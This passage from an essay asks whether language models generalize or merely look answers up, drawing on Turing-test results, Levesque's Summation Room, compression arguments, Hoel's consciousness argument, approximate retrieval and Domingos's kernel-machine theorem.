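These scores can't go straight into Shieber's formula, because his pass mark of 75% applies to sensible replies, while even a perfect imitator would win only half its games. Judges also had to decide who was human rather than whose replies made sense, and some chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The evidence about lookup comes from the conversations themselves, where models with a persona kept up a convincing exchange with strangers across about 800 games.

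The median five-minute conversation had eight messages, about half of them from the judge. If the judge's messages averaged ten words, the judge typed about 40 words, well under the 140 that a table as large as the universe could cover. But Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, only has room for a complete table of prompts of about eight words, so most judges would have gone past its limit by their second message.

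Exact lookup is not a credible explanation of these results, even if the models had seen many of the opening remarks before. Judges don't type at random. In 61% of the games, they made small talk about things like the other party's job or day, and a table could easily contain "What did you do today?" But a good reply also has to fit what came before. Even if judges only ever chose from 1,000 common remarks, four remarks in a row would make 10<sup>12</sup> different conversations, and ten-word replies to all of them would take up more than 30 times as much storage as Llama 3.1 405B. In the 15-minute games, the judge sent about 11 messages, which would make 10<sup>33</sup> conversations. A table that ignored the earlier messages would need only 1,000 entries, but its replies would soon contradict each other.

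The results are weaker evidence that the models can handle unusual input. Judges were most accurate when they did something strange, such as hitting random keys, or told the model to ignore its instructions. This would be expected if the models relied on common conversations in their training data. But Jones and Bergen point out that the judges who tried these tricks may simply have been better at the game.

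Passing the test is weaker evidence of intelligence than it sounds. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73% without changing its parameters. One of the judges' most accurate reasons for calling someone human was that the person didn't know something any AI would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Jones and Bergen do argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. That argument would be more persuasive if the real people had received the same coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done just as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

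Turing also mentioned a version of the game that is better suited to testing for memorization. It has no human competitor and works like an oral examination. Rapaport notes that Turing said people use this version to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner can follow up each answer with a question that depends on it, which makes prepared answers much less useful. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time.

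## What kind of generalization the argument establishes

If a model answers far more questions than it has room to store, it must hold the answers in compressed form, using fewer bits than a full list would take. Compression works only when the answers follow a pattern, so the answers must contain regularities and the model must use some of them. For example, one short instruction can replace a million answers that are all "yes", but the results of a million coin tosses take up nearly as much space compressed as they do in full.

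If each of *N* questions has "yes" or "no" as its right answer, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible lists of answers. A store of *C* bits has only 2<sup>*C*</sup> possible contents, each producing one list, so it can produce at most one in every 2<sup>*N*−*C*</sup> of the possible lists. With 100 questions and 80 bits, that is about one in a million, and every 20 further questions make the fraction a million times smaller. If the answers had no pattern, no method of training could fit them into the model.

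The counting argument doesn't identify the regularities, and they may be trivial. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) imagines a speaker who only ever says "I love the Yankees!" One stored sentence covers every possible prompt, and the replies might pass for those of a fanatical baseball fan. The regularity is that the listener will accept the same reply to anything. Levesque's main example is a task with exact answers and a known rule, which makes it easier to see what a system could be doing instead of looking answers up.

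### The Summation Room

Levesque was responding to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a book that tells him which characters to write in reply to Chinese messages. The people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that good replies don't prove understanding, and that he wouldn't understand Chinese even if he memorized the book. Levesque answered that whether Searle would understand depends on what is in the book. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would contain, so Levesque replaced Chinese with addition.

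The person in Levesque's Summation Room can't add. They receive lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a book explains how to find each total. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. The totals are printed at the bottom level, so the person only has to find the right place. This book needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries and therefore can't exist. A book with 10<sup>20</sup> of the entries would be useless, because the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be one in 10<sup>180</sup>.

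Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying. Book C falls between the two. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Levesque thought such a device was at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The reader uses it to add the numbers to a running total one at a time, and keeps track of the digits that carry over.

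| Book | Stored sums | Lookups needed for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10<sup>200</sup> | 1 |
| C | 10<sup>20</sup> | 20, plus the work on carried digits |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque says that the reader of Book A only looks up answers, while the readers of Books B and C really add. All three look up sums in a table, so the use of a table can't separate lookup from calculation. The reader of Book C does ordinary column addition in a number system with ten billion different digits instead of ten. A book of two-digit sums would let a reader do the same in base 100, and in binary four stored sums are enough.

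His reason is that "addition" usually means a general competence. Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length and numbers of any size. Book A can't be extended this way, because one more number on the list would require ten billion times as many entries. Addition as people normally understand it means taking numbers apart, looking up the sums of the parts and putting the results together.

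Levesque accepts an odd consequence of this answer. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone who had memorized all 10<sup>20</sup> sums could answer in one step, and Levesque would not say that this person could add. Someone who used the same memorized sums to total a list of twenty numbers would be adding. So lookup becomes calculation when the system has to assemble the answer from stored pieces by a method that would also work on longer inputs. Levesque doesn't specify where the change happens, such as whether a list of three numbers would be long enough. But the standard is still useful because a tester can investigate how a system combines the pieces.

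Levesque then argues that once a table of answers is too big to build, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and work on the pieces. He would call any such procedure addition, however bizarre, if it works for any list and uses no outside source of information. He compares it to a method of multiplication published in 1962. For numbers with *n* digits, the number of steps grows as *n*<sup>2</sup> in the school method but only as about *n*<sup>1.58</sup> in the newer one. The newer method looks unlike the school one, yet it is clearly multiplication. This argument is persuasive for a system that never makes a mistake. Tests usually show that language models are right most of the time but not always, which leaves open more possibilities for how they work.

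### Four meanings of generalization

People who say that a language model generalizes may mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The model gives correct answers to inputs it has not seen.
2. The model uses some regularity in the answers.
3. The model uses the rule that in fact generates the answers.
4. The model understands what it is doing.

A system can answer unseen questions correctly by luck, without using any regularity. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) allowed for this when they scored a computer program on IQ tests. They couldn't give the program picture questions, so for each one with *n* options they credited it with 1/*n* of a mark, the average that blind guessing would earn. A large enough sample rules out luck but not outside help. The person in the Summation Room could get every total right by phoning a friend, who would use the pattern in the numbers for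 them.

A system can also use a regularity without using the rule. Suppose a program adds two ten-digit numbers by working out each digit of the answer from only that column and the three columns to its right. A carry from farther away matters only if the digits in each of those three columns add to nine, which happens about one time in a thousand. The program therefore gets more than 99% of possible sums right, although it stores hardly anything. But for 5,999,999,999 + 1 it gives 5,999,990,000. A tester who tried a hundred random sums would probably see no mistakes and conclude that the program had learned to add.

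Finally, a system can use the right rule without understanding it. Levesque points out that the reader of Book B may never have heard of addition, and that the book could print unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. He still says that this person knows how to add, but doesn't know that they are adding. Many people would require more than this for understanding. For instance, someone who understands addition can see at once that if each of the twenty numbers on the list goes up by one, the total goes up by twenty. The reader of Book B would have to do another 600 lookups. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding consists of more abilities like this one or of something else.

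The counting argument, together with a good random sample, supports the claim that a model uses regularities in the answers. It can't show that the model uses the rule that generates the answers, since the carrying shortcut is also far smaller than a table and passes most random tests. One very simple regularity is that similar questions tend to have similar answers, and a model that uses it could still be relying on stored cases.

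Small arithmetic problems don't even support the weaker claim. In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that GPT-3's success counts against this prediction. But there are only a hundred sums of two single digits, so a model could have stored them all. Longer numbers make a better test because, as Guerzhoy observes, an n-gram model of any fixed length cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers.

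### Compactness as a mark of intelligence

Perhaps the difference between Book A and Book B is also the difference between Block's machine and a mind. Dennett suggested this in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that "averts exponential explosion of search". In such an explosion, the work multiplies with every step. The idea came from the artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion.

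Block replied that "averts" could mean two things. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a cleverly reduced version of his table might qualify as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also depend on methods that would explode on longer tasks. A chess player, for instance, can compare possible continuations a few moves ahead but not thirty.

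People may only postpone the explosion, which is a good reason not to require a mind to avoid it completely. Block's other worry is now much weaker for real machines, because Shieber's critical test length is too short for a complete table to postpone the explosion usefully.

Block also called the amendment ad hoc, because its only purpose was to exclude his example. Shieber disagrees, noting that the explosion in Block's machine is in storage rather than search, since finding a reply in the tree takes little work. He argues that the storage limit in his compact conception makes precise people's original objection, which was that the machine had memorized its replies.

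Shieber then restates the condition as a minimum length for the test. The machine must be able to reply sensibly to any conversation at least as long, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of its storage capacity. For a trillion-parameter model, that is only about eight words. Even ELIZA, with its small collection of tricks, easily meets the storage limit, but it fails because it can't reply sensibly to whatever people type. The storage limit rules out the giant table and almost nothing else, and the rest of the definition depends on the quality of the replies. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

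Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed that a machine should have to hold its knowledge in compressed form as well as pass the test. They called a later version of the proposal "non-behavioural", which accepts Block's point that the inside of the machine matters. But it is hard to say how much compression is enough. Nobody thinks a zip program understands English, yet it shrinks English text considerably by using a real regularity, replacing repeated strings of characters with references to earlier copies.

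One response is to treat compression as a scale. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) suggests measuring artificial intelligence by how far a program can compress a standard collection of text. To compress text well, a program has to predict what comes next, so a language model trained to predict the next token is also learning to compress. Mahoney argues that compressing text as well as possible is harder than winning Turing's game. A high score is good evidence that a program has found many regularities, including subtle ones. But the score doesn't show which ones, and a program could still improve it with many narrow shortcuts.

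### Why growth rates matter to philosophers

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends the general idea behind these proposals in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory a task requires grows with the size of the task. In Levesque's example, each number added to the list adds about 30 lookups to the work in Book B but makes Book A ten billion times longer. Growth like Book A's is called exponential. Growth is polynomial if it stays within some fixed power of the task's size, such as its square.

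Aaronson thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth. The distinction between *n* steps and 2*n* steps depends too much on the details of the technology. The distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse to capture differences that people care about, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth avoids both problems.

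Aaronson illustrates this with the largest prime known in 2011, 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also picks out one number, and a simple program would eventually find it. Yet nobody would say that this larger prime was known. His explanation is that mathematicians had an efficient method for writing out the digits of the smaller prime but not for the larger one. If he is right, the ordinary idea of knowing something depends partly on how much work it takes to produce the answer. That supports the common judgement that Book A's reader doesn't know how to add, although finding an entry in Book A takes little work once somebody has filled it in.

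Aaronson applies the same distinction to claims that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at 10<sup>20</sup> bits. A finite table could therefore give every reply a person would give, so no theorem about what computers can compute in principle will rule out passing the test. A sceptic could still claim that every program that passes must grow exponentially with the length of the test, in which case no program could be much smaller than the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it. There is now good evidence against it, at least for short tests, because Llama 3.1 405B passed Jones and Bergen's test with far too little storage for a complete table.

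Some philosophers doubt that any of this bears on the mind. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) replies to Aaronson that a huge table shows only that enough memory can reduce inference to a minimum. On this view, code that mostly "computes" rather than "solves" is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. But anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell computing from solving. Levesque's books suggest that part of the answer is how the amount of stored material grows with the task.

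### Compact machines that may not think

Block's strongest reply to Dennett describes a series of machines that store no giant table and, in his view, still don't think. One, the particle computer, uses physics to work out what a person would type. A more practical version uses a theory of the brain and a record of the state of every neuron. A third uses a theory of psychology and a description of the person's mental mechanisms to work out what those mechanisms would produce. None of these machines has to grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, so a ban on such growth doesn't exclude them.

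To support his judgement about the psychological version, Block replaces its computer with a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. Someone asks the robot, in English, who its favourite philosopher is. A mechanism turns the question into a description of its sound. The small person works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block asks why anyone should suppose the robot thinks, when all it does is manipulate descriptions of your thoughts.

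Block admits that his case here is incomplete, and it gets weaker as the machines become more like people. The particle computer takes no step that corresponds to remembering or comparing philosophers. But the psychological machine has to work through your memories and preferences to predict your answer, so it is hard to say what is missing. The small person doesn't understand English, but neither does any single neuron in your head, so this doesn't settle whether the machine as a whole understands.

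Even so, the examples are a serious problem for defining intelligence by compactness. The particle computer uses the laws of physics, which do generate your replies, so in one sense it uses the right rule. If Block is right about it, a machine can be compact, use the right rule and still understand nothing. He doubted that all the unintelligent machines that could pass the test would share any interesting kind of processing. If they don't, banning one kind of processing could not exclude them all.

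### Hoel's argument against conscious language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) uses lookup tables for the opposite purpose, to argue that language models lack consciousness. He starts from how scientists could test a theory of consciousness. They would use the theory to predict what a system experiences from its internal workings, and infer what it experiences from its behaviour, such as a report of seeing red. They would then check whether the prediction and the inference agree.

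Hoel argues that a theory can fail in two ways. If its predictions depend on internal workings, somebody could replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently. This would change the predictions but not the behavioural evidence, so Hoel counts the theory as false. If its predictions depend only on behaviour, they can never conflict with the observer's inferences, so no experiment could refute the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

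He applies this to a chain of three systems with the same outputs: a lookup table, a simple neural network with one layer of hidden units, and a language model. A table has so little going on inside it that only a theory based on behaviour could call it conscious, so Hoel classifies it as non-conscious. A simple network with one hidden unit for every possible input is just a table in another form. Engineers could replace it with a narrower network that gives the same outputs, and the two networks would differ only in how far they compress those outputs. Since compression can vary while behaviour stays the same, Hoel concludes that consciousness can't depend on compression. Mathematicians have also proved that a wide enough network of this simple kind can approximate a language model's outputs as closely as one likes. A theory on which the model is conscious and the table isn't would therefore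 be false, and a theory on which both are conscious would be trivial.

Hoel thinks people escape the argument because they never stop learning. A person may answer the same question differently when asked again because the first conversation changed their brain. A fixed table can't replace a system that keeps changing. A deployed model's parameters, by contrast, stay fixed, and the software gives the model the whole conversation again with each message. Hoel leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

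In June 2026, the blogger julianrdcosta replied in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that Hoel ignores complexity. The post uses the example of Pythia-12B, a small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes and accepts up to 2,048 tokens. A table of its outputs for every possible input would need 1.8 × 10<sup>9641</sup> bytes. julianrdcosta argues that because nobody could build this table and observe it, there is no behavioural evidence about it to compare with a theory's predictions, and that if imaginary tables are allowed anyway, critics could equally well imagine one for a human being.

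Hoel answers that his substitutes don't have to be buildable. He says physicists would not dismiss a precisely defined machine that would refute general relativity just because it was too big to build. He also points out that the table is only one end of his chain, and that his argument could start from the simple network or from the shortest program with the same outputs.

Hoel is right that a table too large to build can still be used in a thought experiment, and Block used one too. But the table's size matters to Hoel's further assumption that the behavioural evidence for consciousness stays the same when the table replaces the model. Good conversation is evidence of a mind partly because no table in our world could produce it. An observer who learned that the replies came from a table would have good reason to stop inferring a mind from them, just as nobody infers pain from a recording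 of a scream. A theory that called the model conscious and the table non-conscious could then fit the evidence in both cases. Hoel excludes this by requiring observers to judge from behaviour alone, without relying on any theory of consciousness. That rule is stricter than ordinary scientific practice, where researchers use what they know about a system to interpret what it does.

The blogger's title claims too much in the other direction. The impossible size of the table shows that a real system that converses well must have some internal structure, as the counting argument also implies, but it doesn't show that the structure is conscious. Schleisman and Levin's *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity* questions the more basic assumption that consciousness emerges from complex matter at all.

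## Approximate lookup: answering from similar stored cases

A system that has no stored answer to a question can still use the answers it has stored for similar questions. The basic counting argument doesn't rule this out, because one stored case can serve an enormous number of prompts. For example, a system that treats "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Is it going to rain tomorrow?" as similar enough needs only one entry for both.

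### Cases, similarity and combination

Approximate lookup uses a collection of stored cases, each pairing an input with an output. A similarity function measures how close a new input is to each stored input. A combination rule then turns the outputs of the closest cases into an answer. This rule can simply copy the output of the best match.

Yetman describes a program that translates English words into French by comparing their spelling with that of words it has stored. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and it compares words by their pairs of adjacent letters. An exact table couldn't translate "kitty" if it had no entry for it. This program splits "kitty" into ki, it, tt and ty, finds three of the four pairs in "kitten" and none in "cat", and answers *chaton*, which is a reasonable translation.

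But "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en), so the program would translate it as *chaton* too. It would find no match for "puss", which shares no pairs with either entry. Both failures come from the similarity function. A program that compared words by meaning would do much better, but we would then have to explain how it compares meanings.

The combination rule can also do much of the computation. The wall chart stops at 12 × 12, so a child who answers 13 × 12 by copying the nearest entry will say 144, which is 12 too low. Another child might notice that the column runs 120, 132, 144 and continue it to 156, which is correct, and could extend it indefinitely. Both use stored cases, but the second child has more or less calculated the answer. So the claim that a system answers from similar cases has very little content unless it also limits what the similarity function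 and the combination rule can do.

### Retrieval, hash tables and a blurry picture

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a record exactly as it was stored, whereas a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from probabilities, so it can mix parts of several memorized answers and isn't guaranteed to reproduce any one of them. Kambhampati thinks this explains why the models seem creative and why they tend to make things up.

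He contrasts retrieval with principled reasoning. In his view, someone who spots a pattern and guesses the answer is reasoning only if they can also show from first principles that the guess is correct. He admits this is hard to judge from outside. Interviewers may once have learned something about how a candidate thinks by asking "Why are manhole covers round?", but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

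Kambhampati also calls the models "n-gram models on steroids" and counts GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model, since it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. This describes the model's task fairly, but it can't describe how the model stores information, because a table of 3,001-token sequences would be far too large.

Kambhampati's evidence came from models up to GPT-4. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking puzzles and did far worse when his group renamed the objects and actions. He could say then that nothing in the models' training suggested principled reasoning, but training has since changed. As *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) explains, earlier models mostly learned to predict the next word, while reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, go through several stages of training meant to teach them to reason. Kambhampati had already addressed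 part of this change, arguing that extra training on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval from memory. But if every ability that comes from training counts as retrieval, no test result could count against his view.

Walid Saba, in a 2024 essay that Yetman discusses, likens language models to fuzzy hash tables. In an ordinary hash table, a formula turns each input into the number of a storage slot, and a good formula puts even nearly identical inputs in different slots. A fuzzy hash table puts inputs with shared features in the same slot, or bucket, and gives them similar outputs. Saba writes in his title that the models "just recall 'similars'". The AI researcher François Chollet said that language models work by "memorization and interpolation", in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Interpolation means estimating a value from known values on either side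 of it. Chollet thought this could be very useful for familiar tasks, but not where a system has to adapt to something new.

In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. The JPEG format shrinks picture files by discarding detail, and a program that opens the file fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang argued that a model's answers look original because it has kept the gist of its training text without the words. Models do keep only the gist of most of their training text, but they can reproduce some of it exactly, so Chiang went too far when he added that nobody would ever get an exact quotation out of one. Llama 3.1 70B contains a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter*, and *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 could give more than half of the values in two collections of molecular measurements correctly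 to three figures.

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) gives a friendlier version. He describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis" and points out that researchers with the right tools and access can measure how much each training document influenced a reply. He also accepts that models can't memorize everything and don't merely repeat their training text. They generate by formula, but so does much of human culture, and people use formulas to hand down traditions. Shalizi calls the technology "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" and doesn't seem to mean this as an insult.

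### Block's bag of tricks

Block foresaw a machine of this kind in 1981, when he suggested adding "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's to a small set of stored conversation trees.

ELIZA already used a crude form of approximate lookup. The program ranked its keywords, with "father" above "everybody", and treated any two sentences with the same top keyword as similar. It could build a reply by swapping pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It also stored sentences containing "my" to reuse later. If a user mentioned that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, and later typed something with no keyword, the program could ask whether the two were connected. When everything else failed, it used stock lines such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" A few hundred lines of code could therefore answer any sentence, but the answers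 were rarely good and never stayed good for long.

In Block's hybrid, the trees would presumably handle common conversations and the tricks the rest. He expected that many such tricks might "reduce the memory load without making the machine any smarter". This is plausible for keywords and swapped pronouns, but much less so for tricks good enough to keep up a conversation about anything. As McDermott objected, finding those would amount to doing artificial intelligence research. Block's point that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion is more useful here, because it raises the question of how far similarity can postpone it.

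### How many cases are enough

Suppose that *d* numbers between 0 and 1 describe everything about a prompt that affects its answer. Dividing each number's range into steps of size *e* sorts the possible prompts into (1/*e*)<sup>*d*</sup> cells. If prompts in the same cell share an answer but neighbouring cells can have unrelated answers, the system needs a stored case for every cell.

| Numbers that matter (*d*) | Cases needed, *e* = 0.5 | Cases needed, *e* = 0.1 | Cases needed, *e* = 0.05 |
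|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10<sup>5</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 20 | About a million | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |

With *d* = 10 and *e* = 0.1, a trillion-parameter model has room for 360 bits per case, or about 70 words of English, so it could easily store every case. With *d* = 20 and the same *e*, there are 28 million cases for every bit of storage. Halving *e* to 0.05 makes it impossible to store every case even with *d* = 10.

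The cases also have to come from the training text, and a text of 15 trillion tokens would leave nearly all of the 10<sup>20</sup> cells empty.

However, nobody can tell what *d* is by looking at a prompt. Models represent each token by thousands of numbers, which would put *d* far beyond the values in the table, but those numbers don't vary independently. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Yoshua Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) makes the related point that if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, only the dimensions of the surface count. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate a dot on it. A good similarity function can also ignore differences that don't affect the answer, such as whether the user wrote "please".

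The size of *e* depends on how quickly answers change. If a small change in the prompt usually doesn't change the answer, the cells can be large and the system needs few of them. If answers change in a regular way, as they do down a column of the multiplication chart, a good combination rule can fill in whole regions from a few cases. The counting argument therefore rules out approximate lookup only where answers change quickly, in many independent ways, and in a pattern the combination rule can't continue.

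### One changed word

In arithmetic, changing one digit of a question can change most of the digits in the answer. For example, 4,817 × 96 is 462,432, but 4,817 × 97 is 467,249, which differs in four of the six digits. If only the first product were stored, it would work as a rough estimate of the second, since it is only about 1% off, but it wouldn't help anyone who needed the exact answer.

Negation can be a worse problem for approximate lookup. Suppose a prompt describes a light that is off and twenty people who walk past its switch. For each person, the prompt says either that they flip the switch or that they don't, and it ends by asking whether the light is on. There are 2<sup>20</sup> versions of this prompt, or about a million. Suppose a system has stored every version but one. The twenty closest matches to the missing prompt each differ from it in what one person does, so all twenty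 have the opposite answer, and a system that copies the answer from the closest match will be wrong even though it has stored every other version.

Mathematicians call this the parity problem, because the answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux used it to prove a limit on kernel machines, which were among the most widely used learning methods of the time. A kernel machine is approximate lookup in a precise mathematical form. Its output for an input *x* is

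*f*(*x*) = *b* + *α*<sub>1</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *α*<sub>*n*</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are stored examples, *K* is a similarity function called the kernel, each *α* is the weight of one example, and *b* is a constant. The theorem covers the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve. If such a machine stores possible inputs as its examples and solves the parity problem for *d* switches, at least 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> of them must have a weight other than zero. In other words, it has to use half of all possible inputs.

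The proof is short enough to outline.

1. Without the constant *b*, every input with an even number of flips needs a positive weight and every input with an odd number needs a negative one. Bengio and colleagues prove this by building up from one switch to *d*.
2. Half of the inputs are even and half are odd. If fewer than half have a non-zero weight, at least one even input and one odd input must both have a weight of zero.
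3. Someone can remove the constant *b* by adding one fixed amount to every weight, without changing any of the outputs.
4. Those two inputs now have the same weight. But according to step 1, their weights must have opposite signs, which is a contradiction.

With twenty people, the machine needs 524,288 stored examples, which a modern computer can easily hold. With fifty, it needs about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, more than 150 times the number of bits in the trillion-parameter model. Bengio and colleagues mention that a kernel machine trained on parity can even get its training examples right and new ones systematically wrong.

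They concede that parity looks like a toy problem, and most questions people ask a chatbot are nothing like it. Their general result is less artificial. For one standard family of local methods, if *n* examples give a certain accuracy in one dimension, the same accuracy in *d* dimensions requires roughly *n*<sup>(4+*d*)/5</sup> examples. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, twenty dimensions require about four billion.

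All of this depends on the similarity function. Parity is very easy to describe, and Bengio and colleagues note that a system biased toward functions with short computer programs would learn it easily. If the similarity function compared only the number of flips, not who made them, the lookup system would need only 21 stored cases, one for each number from 0 to 20. If it compared only whether the number of flips was odd or even, the system would need two. But working out whether the number is odd or even is the whole problem, so the similarity function would have solved it before any lookup took place.

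### Language models that really do retrieve

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that literally retrieves stored cases. They ran an ordinary trained network over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position they stored the list of numbers the network had computed for the preceding text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system computed the list for the new text and found the 1,024 closest stored lists. It then assigned probabilities to the tokens stored with those lists, giving closer matches more weight, and averaged these probabilities with the network's own.

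This cut the system's perplexity from about 18.7 to about 16.1, with no further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The result shows that similar stored cases contain a lot of information about what comes next. It supports the retrieval view less than it seems to, because the system relied on the trained network to measure similarity. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, later found that such systems do well on tasks that mostly need memory but struggle to combine several facts, even when the right facts are among those retrieved.

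Infini-gram, by Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), doesn't use a neural network. It looks for the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in a collection of five trillion tokens, and predicts whatever came next there. Its similarity function is therefore about as simple as possible. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, which is impressive for a method that only searches for exact matches. But many tokens are easy to guess, such as the end of a long word, and a system that gets about half of its tokens wrong can't write a coherent paragraph. At seven bytes per token, its index takes up about 35 terabytes, while a trillion 16-bit parameters take up two terabytes.

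Timothy Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far simple statistics could reproduce a trained transformer's predictions. The rules used n-gram counts with some flexibility, such as skipping a word in the middle. For small transformers, the most probable next token matched the one given by the best rule in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose the best rule at each position by comparing the rules with the transformer's own prediction. A system with only the rules would need another way to choose among them, and that choice could require most of the intelligence.

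### Is a learned similarity function a representation?

Yetman replies to the retrieval view that approximate retrieval is one way a system could use representations, so it isn't evidence that language models have none. To put "kitty" in the right bucket, the translation program has to compare it with stored descriptions of what words in that bucket are like, and Yetman calls those descriptions learned representations of the input. Likewise, a system could judge grammar by comparing sentences with stored patterns of syntax. Yetman answers Chiang in the same way, arguing that compressing text is a plausible way to form representations.

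Yetman counts an internal state as representing a feature if the state carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in circumstances.

The "kitten" bucket arguably meets all these conditions for spelling, but it doesn't meet them for kittens, as the "kitchen" example shows. This is no objection to Yetman's argument, which deliberately leaves open what language models represent. But it limits what the argument achieves, because a sceptic can agree that a model represents its input and still suspect that the representations are shallow.

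Yetman discusses BERT, an earlier language model used to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. For example, it would be likely to classify "The man bit the dog" as following from "The dog bit the man". This shortcut worked on common test questions but failed on questions designed to expose it. Yetman concludes that robustness depends on the task and the setting, so whether a shortcut like BERT's counts as a representation depends on which behaviour one is trying to explain. This view is sensible, but it means that "the model uses representations" can describe anything from a word-overlap shortcut to a full understanding of the sentence.

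The reply therefore refutes the claim that language models have stored pairs and no representations. It is much less effective against Kambhampati, who accepts that approximate models of the world can be extracted from them but denies that they can check their guesses by a sound procedure. A system could have excellent representations and still lack such a procedure. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* grants that language models don't understand or know things in the demanding philosophical sense, but its title still calls what they do "reasoning", so some of this disagreement is clearly about how to use words.

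### Domingos's theorem

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos raised the same question in a stronger mathematical form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, by many small adjustments to its parameters. Domingos proved that the output of any model trained this way is approximately a sum over its training examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input. He concluded that deep networks, like other kernel machines, in effect memorize their data and use it directly for prediction.

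The idea behind the proof is simple bookkeeping.

1. Each step of training is a sum of small pushes on the parameters, one from each training example.
2. A push that improves the answer to one example also shifts the answer to every other input. The shift is large if both answers depend on the parameters in the same way.
3. To measure this, take the gradient of the output at each of the two inputs, meaning a list of how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
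4. Add up all the shifts from the beginning of training to the end. The final answer to *x* is the answer of the untrained model plus everything that the training examples contributed.

The result is *y*(*x*) = *b* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>), where *b* is the output of the untrained model. *K*, which Domingos calls the path kernel, is the similarity from step 3 accumulated over all of training. He describes the trained parameters as a superposition of the training examples, all stored on top of one another.

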